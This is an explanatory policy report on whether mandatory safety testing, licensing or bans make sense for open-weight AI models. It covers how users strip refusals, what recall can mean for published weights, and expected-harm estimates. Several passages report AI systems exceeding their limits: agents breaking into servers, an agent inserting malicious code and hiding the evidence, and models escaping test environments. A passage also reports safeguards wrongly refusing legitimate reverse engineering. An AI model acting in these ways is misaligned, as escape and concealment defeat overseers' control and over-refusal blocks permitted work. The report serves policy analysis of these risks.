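# Whether Licensing or Banning Open-Weight Releases Is a Coherent Response to Failed Safety Testing

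## Open-weight models and the dispute over testing them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and some members of the United States Congress proposed requiring safety tests for the most capable models and allowing a government to stop those that fail. Such a rule is contentious for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall a file that others have copied, and anyone who has the file can remove the protections that the developer trained into it. The dispute is over whether the rule would therefore in effect ban capable open-weight models, and whether a ban would be a sensible response to a failed test.

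### Running a model on one's own machines

An insurance company that wants software to sort and summarise customers' letters can pay for a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights. The insurer's computers send each letter to servers that the developer controls or authorises, and the servers return a summary. This arrangement, known as hosted access, takes the letters outside the insurer's own systems and lets the developer monitor the traffic, refuse certain requests and close the account.

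The insurer can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It pays for hardware and electricity, and nobody outside the company sees the letters or can switch the model off. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device. If the insurer has no suitable machines, it can rent the same model from a cloud company. Any firm with servers may offer a model whose weights are public. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, attributes much of the low price of Chinese models to competition among these hosts.

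Suppose the downloaded model works well on ordinary letters but makes errors on the insurer's policy codes. The insurer's engineers can train the finished model further on a few thousand old letters paired with correct summaries. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs a small fraction of the original training. It changes the model's weights, so the insurer ends up with a variant the original developer has never seen.

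Users of open-weight models can also avoid safeguards, meaning any measures that are supposed to stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban users on its own servers, but not when people run the model on their own hardware. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but users can undo this with further training or by editing the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". A search for "abliterated", the term for a model stripped of its refusals, returned more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. That figure is good evidence that removal is common, but weaker evidence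 of danger, because removing refusals doesn't make a weak model more capable.

Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because a developer can publish the weights while withholding the full training code and the data. An open-source model has public source code. Some models, such as those in the Kimi series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can be both.

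Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. With a lag that short, a rule written for the most capable closed models may apply to open-weight models within months.

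### June to August 2026

The argument over testing began with closed models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI under which developers may give the government early access to their models. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk notes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 June Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published an essay saying that the order should go further and that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), judged that this position went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

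Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. Its duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training), provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to publish the results and engage an independent evaluator.

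Anthropic was tentative about blocking models and set out possible approaches that lawmakers could combine. One would let an agency act when an assessment finds that a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency might impose fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, require limits on models already in use. Another approach would require the agency to seek any of these remedies in court. The framework has no provision on open weights. A company that publishes weights would be covered if it met the same size thresholds as any other company, and the text does not specify how an evaluator should count "active safeguards" on weights that anyone can alter.

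In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced closed models for nearly three weeks. On 12 July Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open weights who writes the newsletter Interconnects, warned of policy action that could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that earlier waves of hostility to open models had passed, but none had coincided with real enforcement against the closed models of the day.

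Moonshot then released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The release turned a technical worry about open-weight models into a commercial and diplomatic one. By then, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

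On 20 July Axios reported that administration officials had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese models. According to a summary by the trade news site PPC Land, they had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect stop Americans from accessing those laboratories' models unless they had a licence. They had also considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked each plan, but the balance had since shifted towards restriction. One source described the newer approach as slower and more durable than an outright ban, relying on procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department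 answered requests for comment.

People often conflated the two kinds of restriction now under discussion. The plans that Axios described would restrict models based on where they came from, while Anthropic's proposal would restrict them based on how they did in an assessment. The first could restrict a harmless Chinese model, and the second a dangerous American one.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that prohibition is the wrong response. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, counted 25 signatories at the launch, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the first weekend, and Microsoft put the total at more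 than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August. OpenAI had already moved some way towards the letter's position. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though he stopped short of opposing a ban outright, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

The letter's signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They took no position on whether a capable model should have to be tested before release, so a company could sign the letter and favour mandatory testing without contradicting itself.

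Anthropic did not sign. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. He also asked for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and said the testing would have to be global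 and include China to be effective.

Amodei's denial covers a ban on open weights as a category. He praised open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" as a public good, but did not say what should happen to one that has them and fails testing. He wrote that testing should show whether open models pose a higher risk and whether developers can mitigate it, and that nobody should decide this in advance. Yet in the same post he said that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that nobody can withdraw released weights. The August Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* called the statement "ambiguous" and remarked that nobody admits to leading the side opposed to open weights.

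In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) recounts how the dispute resumed on the social network X in mid-August. Amodei posted a defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him and the company on a podcast. Amodei favoured rules that address the particular dangers of open-weight models while still allowing them to exist. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that license drivers. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would handicap itself because China accepts no such constraint. According to Sacks, Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute".

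In that exchange, Sacks objected to delay and central control. A separate objection, that mandatory testing amounts to a ban, draws on Amodei's own premises. If no safeguard on published weights can hold, a sufficiently capable open-weight model can never pass a test that counts only safeguards that hold. The rule would then ban such models in practice without naming them. Advocates of open models had already raised a similar concern, that a crackdown on distillation could restrict even independently built models.

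### Later turns, September to December

In the autumn, the argument moved from posts to bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had already proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That bill centres on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. In October, news emerged of a draft bill from Anthropic itself. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if a federal judge ordered the suspension and the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. These terms are narrower than the "significant risk" of the June framework, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute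 for Law & AI considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler took the opposite approach on 10 November with the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before deployment. Gottheimer also sponsored a separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a FRONTIER Act that one of the bill's authors was still rewriting.

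The companies with the most to lose from a ban on open weights had begun to withhold some weights themselves. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, while Beijing was drafting export limits on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. Caution may not be the only reason, since a company also earns more from a model that customers cannot run themselves.

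DeepSeek's policy of 3 December is more telling because it sets out the company's reasoning. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's own website or servers does not by itself authorise publication of the weights. Before publishing them, the company intends to test the model without the protections of its hosted service, which is closer to what someone who downloaded the weights would have. *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (Exame, 2026) stresses that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model or given up open distribution. The policy is a voluntary commitment that no regulator enforces, but it shows that a developer known for open releases considers it reasonable to make them conditional on a test.

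### What would make the response coherent

Much of the public argument has been about motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but points to the commercial stake that OpenAI and Anthropic have in holding off cheaper rivals. Some signatories of the July letter had a stake too, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Such motives are a reason to read a proposal closely, but they do not determine whether it makes sense.

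The parties to the dispute have not defined "coherent," so this report uses the three questions below to give the word a fixed meaning. The questions do not come from any bill or company policy.

Withholding a model's weights addresses some reasons for failing a safety test but not others. If an evaluator finds that a model will help design a pathogen once someone removes its refusals, keeping the weights private, with filters and monitoring around the hosted version, addresses the cause. But if the model escapes its developer's control while running on the developer's own servers, refusing permission to publish the weights would leave the original danger in place.

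A licensing rule or ban should treat models with the same residual risk alike, whether their weights are public or private and whether their developers work in California or in China. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards that will actually operate. Two models with the same capabilities may differ in residual risk because only one of them can lose its safeguards, so an even-handed rule may still restrict open-weight models more.

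An authority can block an open-weight release only if the developer is within its jurisdiction and the files are not yet public. After publication, it can still give orders to insurers and to cloud companies that rent out the model, but it has far less control over people who keep copies on private disks.

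## Releasing weights and deploying a model

A developer that sells hosted access to a model and a developer that publishes the model's weights have both deployed it, meaning they have made it available for use. Suppose a researcher shows a month later that the model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. The developer hosting the model can switch it off, but the developer that published the weights can delete only its own copy.

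Releasing weights is the form of deployment that leaves the developer with the least control. Several other arrangements lie between limiting a model to the developer's staff and posting its weights on a public website. They matter to the dispute over testing because an authority that refuses publication may still allow some of them.

### Degrees of access

Once a model is in use, its developer may be able to monitor it (see who uses it and for what), patch it (replace the model or its filters with a corrected version) or stop it. The table shows how much of this control the developer keeps under each arrangement.

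| Arrangement | Monitor | Patch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use that the developer logs | At once | At once |
| Access for vetted testers | Fully on the developer's servers; by agreement if testers hold a copy | At once on the servers; testers with a copy must install the new version | End the access, or demand that testers delete their copy |
| Hosted access | Requests, answers and accounts | At once, for every user | At once, for one user or for all |
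| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the customer's training data and the resulting variant | At once for the original model; each variant may need retraining | At once, for one variant or for all |
| Weights given to partners under contract | Whatever the contract obliges partners to report | Only where the partner installs the new version | Through the contract or a court, against known holders |
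| Weights published to all | Public reports of use and misuse | Only for people who choose to download the new version | Only the developer's own download page and servers |

Full control is no guarantee of safety, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed.

Outside testers can work through the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights. With a copy, they can retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what it does without them, but each copy is another place the weights can leak from. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which drew on a workshop held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024, favours outside testing but warns that careless handling can expose a model to further risks.

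Partnership on AI acknowledges that users can get even a closed, hosted model to give answers it should withhold. However, the developer can notice and respond faster than it could if it had released the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control over the model. The insurer from the earlier example could upload its old letters and summaries, and the developer's servers would train a variant on them without sending the insurer the weights. A malicious customer could upload examples that teach the model to stop refusing harmful requests, but the developer can inspect the examples, test the variant before switching it on, and delete it later if it proves harmful.

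A developer loses much of its control over a model when it gives someone else the weights. A business partner with the file can copy or alter it without the developer seeing. The developer still knows who its partners are, can sue them, and can require audits and deletion by contract, but it cannot be certain that a partner has deleted every copy.

A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has them. It can attach a copyright licence that forbids harmful uses, but it has to find the people who break the terms before it can enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model or make it harder to find. Partnership on AI observes that such enforcement relies on user logins, so it works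 better against people who upload models than against people who download them.

Developers can combine these arrangements. In a staged release, they begin with hosted access for a small group, widen it as evidence accumulates, and publish the weights last, if at all. They can also publish other components, such as the training data or safety tools, while keeping the weights private. Outside researchers could then look for biases in the data without the developer giving up control of the model.

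### How laws draw the line

American legislators have mostly covered all of these arrangements with one broad definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Selling hosted access counts as deployment because customers use the model. Giving the weights to one partner or publishing them also counts.

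The definition excludes access that a developer gives someone mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model. This exception depends on the purpose of the access, regardless of how much control the developer keeps. The definition therefore covers letting a customer send requests to a closely monitored server, but not giving a tester the complete weights for an evaluation.

The bill also mentions weight release in its definition of a "substantial modification", which is a significant change to a model's deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, "releasing a model weight" and adding a new feature. A developer would have to publish a report, including its risk assessments and their results, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

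The clause adds little for a company that publishes weights on the first day, since a new model needs a report anyway, but it matters for a company that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. Even then, the wording is somewhat circular, because a weight release counts as a substantial modification if it calls for an assessment, and the developer must do an assessment if the release is a substantial modification. The bill would give a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to write proper criteria. It also lists weight release beside two changes that, unlike a weight release, a developer can quickly reverse. A developer would have to reassess the risk before publishing, but the bill does not hold published weights to a stricter standard than a new feature.

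An earlier California law defines deployment in almost the same words and has the same exception for development and evaluation. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not define substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

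A developer that publishes the weights of a model it already hosts could therefore argue that it has modified nothing, since the weights are unchanged. The FRONTIER Act rules out this argument because its definition covers changes in how the developer deploys a model as well as changes to the model.

Neither text treats internal use as deployment, but both regulate it. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement can apply before anyone outside the company has used the model.

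The EU's AI Act starts from product law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model "for distribution or use" in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. One concept again covers both hosted access, as "use", and published weights, as "distribution". A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is probably engaged in a commercial activity, but a hobbyist who publishes a model for fun probably isn't.

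EU law also treats some published models more leniently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from certain documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

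### What recall could mean for published weights

According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This power seems to contradict the claim that nobody can take back published weights. Before asking, the Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding.

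The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, the finished products that contain models, but not for models themselves. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy that marks the 2026 amendments, still applies both definitions to systems. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system's supply to the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get the system back to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

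Withdrawal also works fairly well for published weights. The developer can take down its download page and ask Hugging Face and the cloud companies to remove their copies, which makes the model harder for new users to obtain.

Recall is more difficult. Sending back a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy. A business or cloud company can take a model out of service if it is willing to cooperate. Disabling the model remotely would require some kind of switch inside the weights, which the holder could look for and remove. Researchers have proposed models that break when someone tries to strip their safeguards, but Partnership on AI described that work as fairly early-stage.

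The definition does refer to measures "aiming to" achieve these results, so a provider might comply by doing everything it can, even if copies survive. It would delete the files under its control, warn known users and publish instructions for replacing the model. The insurer would probably follow those instructions. Ordinary product recalls also rely on owners wanting the fix, as the owner of a car with faulty brakes does, but a person who downloaded a model for its dangerous capability doesn't want to replace it.

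The definition of recall may also not cover that person, because it concerns systems supplied to "deployers". The Act excludes from that term anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 93 allows requests to providers, which leaves out most people who hold a copy.

The power is therefore most useful for restricting supply before the weights are public. The Commission might let a provider keep running a hosted service and ask it not to publish the weights. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before they are first supplied to the market, so the Commission arguably could not use Article 93 to stop a model's first release. If so, the power would work only if the developer hosted the model for some time, perhaps months, before publishing the weights.

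### The cost of a missed danger

Safety tests make mistakes, and a mistake costs more if nobody can correct it afterwards. Some invented numbers show how much more.

Suppose a model passes a safety test with a serious danger that the evaluators missed. The danger causes 1 unit of harm a month, and people discover it after 3 months. If the model is hosted, the developer then stops the harm, which totals 3 units. If the weights are public, the harm continues after the discovery and totals 36 units over 36 months.

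Before release nobody knows whether the test has missed anything. Suppose that there is a 5% chance of such a miss. The expected harm is that probability multiplied by the harm per month and by the number of months for which the danger lasts:

- hosted model: 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.15 units
- published model: 0.05 × 1 × 36 = 1.8 units

The published model has 12 times the expected harm of the hosted one, although the two are identical and went through the same test. An authority that accepts an expected harm of 0.15 units from a hosted model, and wants to hold a published one to the same limit, would have to cut the chance of a miss from 1 in 20 to 1 in 240. It could require longer, more thorough testing before publication. Or it could set the pass mark lower on the scale of dangerous capability, so that a model whose danger the evaluators underestimated would still be fairly harmless.

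This argument for a stricter pass mark for weight release does not depend on opposing open models. Partnership on AI records a similar suggestion from participants in the 2024 workshop, that open models should face a higher bar in evaluations because their developers have fewer ways to reduce the risk after release.

However, the factor of 12 comes entirely from the assumptions, several of which favour the hosted model. The next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

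| Assumption | Harm if hosted | Harm if published | Expected harm, hosted | Expected harm, published | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 36 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 12 |
| People discover the danger after 12 months | 12 | 36 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 10% chance that thieves spread the hosted weights | 6.3 | 36 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 5.7 |
| Equally dangerous open model appears after 7 months | 3 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
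| Harm shrinks by 10% each month | 2.7 | 9.8 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 3.6 |
| The last three changes together | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.8 |

Hosting a model lets its developer stop it, but this is much less useful if problems are discovered slowly. A developer that doesn't monitor its servers, or is reluctant to switch off a profitable product, won't use that ability. Publication may even help people discover problems faster, because outside researchers can examine the weights directly.

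Stealing a hosted model's weights has nearly the same effect as publishing them. The third row includes an assumed 10% chance that somebody steals the weights and spreads them before the developer acts, in which case the harm lasts the full 36 months. A thief who keeps the weights secret might do less harm, or more if the thief is a capable government.

Competitors can also imitate a hosted model by training on its answers, or reach the same capability on their own. The table uses seven months, the upper end of the lag in cyber capabilities that Hedlin cites for open-weight models. If an equally dangerous open model appears after seven months, the first release causes only the harm done before then, because later harm would have happened anyway. This correction is the largest in the table, but it assumes the second developer is free to publish. If an authority held every developer to the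 same test, some of those later releases would not happen.

Published models also go out of date. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This suggests ordinary users move quickly to newer models. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because an old model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear.

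Better defences are a stronger reason to expect the harm to shrink. When a software company fixes a flaw, a model that can exploit it becomes less useful to an attacker, and defenders can use open models to find flaws sooner. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build. Harm could also grow for a while, as people learn to get more out of the weights and the hardware to run them becomes cheaper. Assuming that harm falls by a constant 10% a month is therefore reasonable for some dangers but generous for others.

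With the last three corrections combined, the published model has less than twice the expected harm of the hosted one. The ratio stays above 1 because, in this simple calculation, the worst that can happen to hosted weights is that they become public. A stricter pass mark for publication is still justified, but it could be anything from slightly to very much stricter, depending on the danger. The calculation also omits the benefits of publication, which an authority would have to weigh before refusing it.

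### Cases that do not fit neatly

A developer whose weights are stolen has not deployed the model under either American text, because it has not made the model available to anyone, but it loses control as completely as if it had published the weights. Both texts deal with this through security duties and incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, any theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. In California, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the developer has 15 days to report it. The federal version makes more sense if the concern is that the loss of control can't be reversed, because the time to act is before copies spread.

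Leaks also limit what refusing a release can achieve. If an authority forbids publishing a model's weights but neglects their security, it protects the public only until someone steals them.

When a cloud company hosts somebody else's published weights, the service looks to customers like any other hosted model. The company can monitor requests, add filters and close accounts, and Partnership on AI urges such companies to do so. But these measures apply only to the company's own service, and a customer who loses an account can go to a competitor or download the weights. For the purposes of a safety test, the model therefore counts as published, even if most people use it through a monitored service.

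If a model is so large that few people own the hardware to run it, most users will have to go through a host, and cooperation among the main hosts could stop a good deal of misuse. Partnership on AI found it unclear how much users prefer cloud versions to running models themselves. Current laws also give hosts little reason to cooperate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that provide computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

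When someone modifies a published model and uploads the result, it can be unclear who has released what. Suppose a biology student downloads a model that passed its test, trains it further on papers about viruses and uploads the new version. That version may be dangerous in a way the original was not, and the original developer never saw it and cannot remove it. The student is unlikely to count as a frontier developer under SB 53, which reserves that term for someone who uses, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. In the EU, the student might in some circumstances take on duties, because the European Commission recognises that people who modify a model can become its providers.

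SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down modified versions of their models as well as the originals. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions and finds it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The duty was close to impossible to fulfil for published weights, so a developer could have complied only by not publishing. Under the narrower FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would normally extend to modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not bind a student working alone.

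Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. Whoever decides on the first release is in effect also deciding on the modified versions, so they have to judge the model together with the changes that people can be expected to make.

The last case is a developer that hosts a model and later publishes the same weights. Under EU law, the model reaches the market once, when the hosted service opens, and publishing the weights counts as a further supply of the same model. According to the European Commission, models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 come under the AI Act only from 2 August 2027. A company that opened a hosted service in July 2025 and published the weights a year later could therefore claim the longer deadline, even though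 it gave up control of the model well after the cut-off. A rule meant to address the irrevocability of publishing weights would treat publication as a separate event with its own date and test.

Hosting a model before publishing its weights has a clear safety benefit. Suppose that three months of hosted use reveal 80% of the dangers that the test missed, and that the developer publishes the weights only if nothing turns up. With the earlier numbers, a missed danger then causes 3 units of harm in four cases out of five and 36 units in the fifth, or 9.6 on average. At a 5% chance of a miss, the expected harm is 0.48 units, compared with 1.8 for immediate publication.

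The 80% figure is probably too high for dangers that depend on removing safeguards. During the hosted period the filters are running and the model still refuses, so three months without incident may only show that the safeguards worked. That record is poor evidence of what the model will do once the safeguards are removed.

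## What it means for a model to fail a safety test

A news report that a model "failed" a safety test might mean that the model can help someone make a pathogen, that its filters let too much through, that it ignored its instructions, or that nobody tested it properly. The right remedy and the case for keeping the weights private both depend on which of these the evaluators found.

### Four findings and their remedies

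| Finding | Main remedy | Reason to withhold the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | Remove the capability, or limit who can use it | Yes, unless the developer can remove it durably |
| The safeguards are too weak | Strengthen them and test again | Only if there is a dangerous capability behind them |
| The model itself behaves unsafely | Retrain it and contain it, inside the company too | Until the developer fixes it, but withholding alone is not enough |
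| The test is missing or unsound | Do a proper test and perhaps fine the developer | Only until the test is finished |

One harmful answer can be evidence of both a dangerous capability and weak safeguards, so people easily confuse the two. Suppose a tester gets past a hosted model's refusals and receives a working plan for a cyberattack. The developer can improve its filters within days and ask the tester to try again. The model is as capable as before, but the new filters may be enough on the developer's own servers. If the tester had received only nonsense, the refusals would have been just as weak, but the danger would have been much smaller.

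Better filters don't help a developer that intends to publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable tools that run alongside the model. The developer would have to remove the dangerous capability from the model or keep the weights private.

Unsafe behaviour is a different problem, because the danger doesn't depend on a malicious user. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes several cases. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and then tried to hide the evidence. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test because an outside testing company had misconfigured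 the environment, and it altered another company's internal systems. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but didn't break into anything.

Withholding the weights does not remove this danger, and it is unclear how much publishing them adds to it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. Even so, a developer that knows about a flaw has good reason to fix it before publishing, while it can still correct every copy.

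A missing or unsound test gives no information about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's framework lists three violations of this kind: the developer hasn't completed and published the required reports, the evaluator isn't independent or qualified enough, or the evaluator had too little time or access. It makes sense to hold back the weights until the model has been properly tested, since publication can't be undone. But an agency that treated an unfinished evaluation as proof of danger would ban harmless models from disorganised companies.

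### The model as shipped and the model as modified

When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, the model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better in biology, and the copy scored above the human experts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier open-weight releases in which developers measured only how often the released version refused.

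Both scores are accurate, but for different users. The insurer's staff have no reason to strip out the model's refusals, so they will use it more or less as shipped. Someone planning an attack will use a modified copy. An evaluator of a hosted model can concentrate on the shipped version because the developer controls what users can change. When the weights are published, testing the shipped version shows what ordinary or careless users will encounter, but not what the model will do for the people who worry governments most.

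To test the model as modified, the evaluator has to decide how much skill, money and data the imagined attacker has. The same model might pass if the attacker is an amateur with a laptop and fail if it is a well-funded laboratory. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and computing time worth millions of dollars, who could collect specialised data but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Excluding groups that could train such a model is sensible, since they would gain little from the release, but the choice among less capable attackers is fairly arbitrary.

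Few developers do this kind of test. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 partly addresses this by providing for testing without the hosted service's protections. But a model may still refuse requests without those protections, so evaluators would also need to test a copy that doesn't refuse.

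### Two standards for passing

Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both concern catastrophic risk, but they set different standards for passing. Under the framework, a model fails if it poses a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", taking "active safeguards" into account. This is clear enough for a hosted model, because the evaluator assesses it together with the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer operates.

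For published weights, the wording can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the developer deploys the model when it publishes the weights. The trained refusals are active then, so they count, and the evaluator tests the model as shipped. On the broad reading, the model is deployed wherever someone runs it, and a safeguard counts only where it still works, so the refusals would count when the insurer runs the model but not when the attacker does.

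The broad reading fits the rest of the text better. The framework defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and anyone can foresee that people will strip the refusals from a popular model. It would also require developers to publish a system card, an account of a model's tests and risks, when they deploy a model "under materially weaker safeguards" than an earlier one of similar capability. Releasing the weights of a model previously available only through a hosted service would seem to qualify.

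Another clause would require the agency to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", which could help a developer that wants to publish a model's weights. The developer could argue that the model must pass because an equally capable closed model did. The obvious reply is that the same standard can produce different results when one model keeps its safeguards and the other doesn't. Lawmakers could avoid the argument by saying so in the statute.

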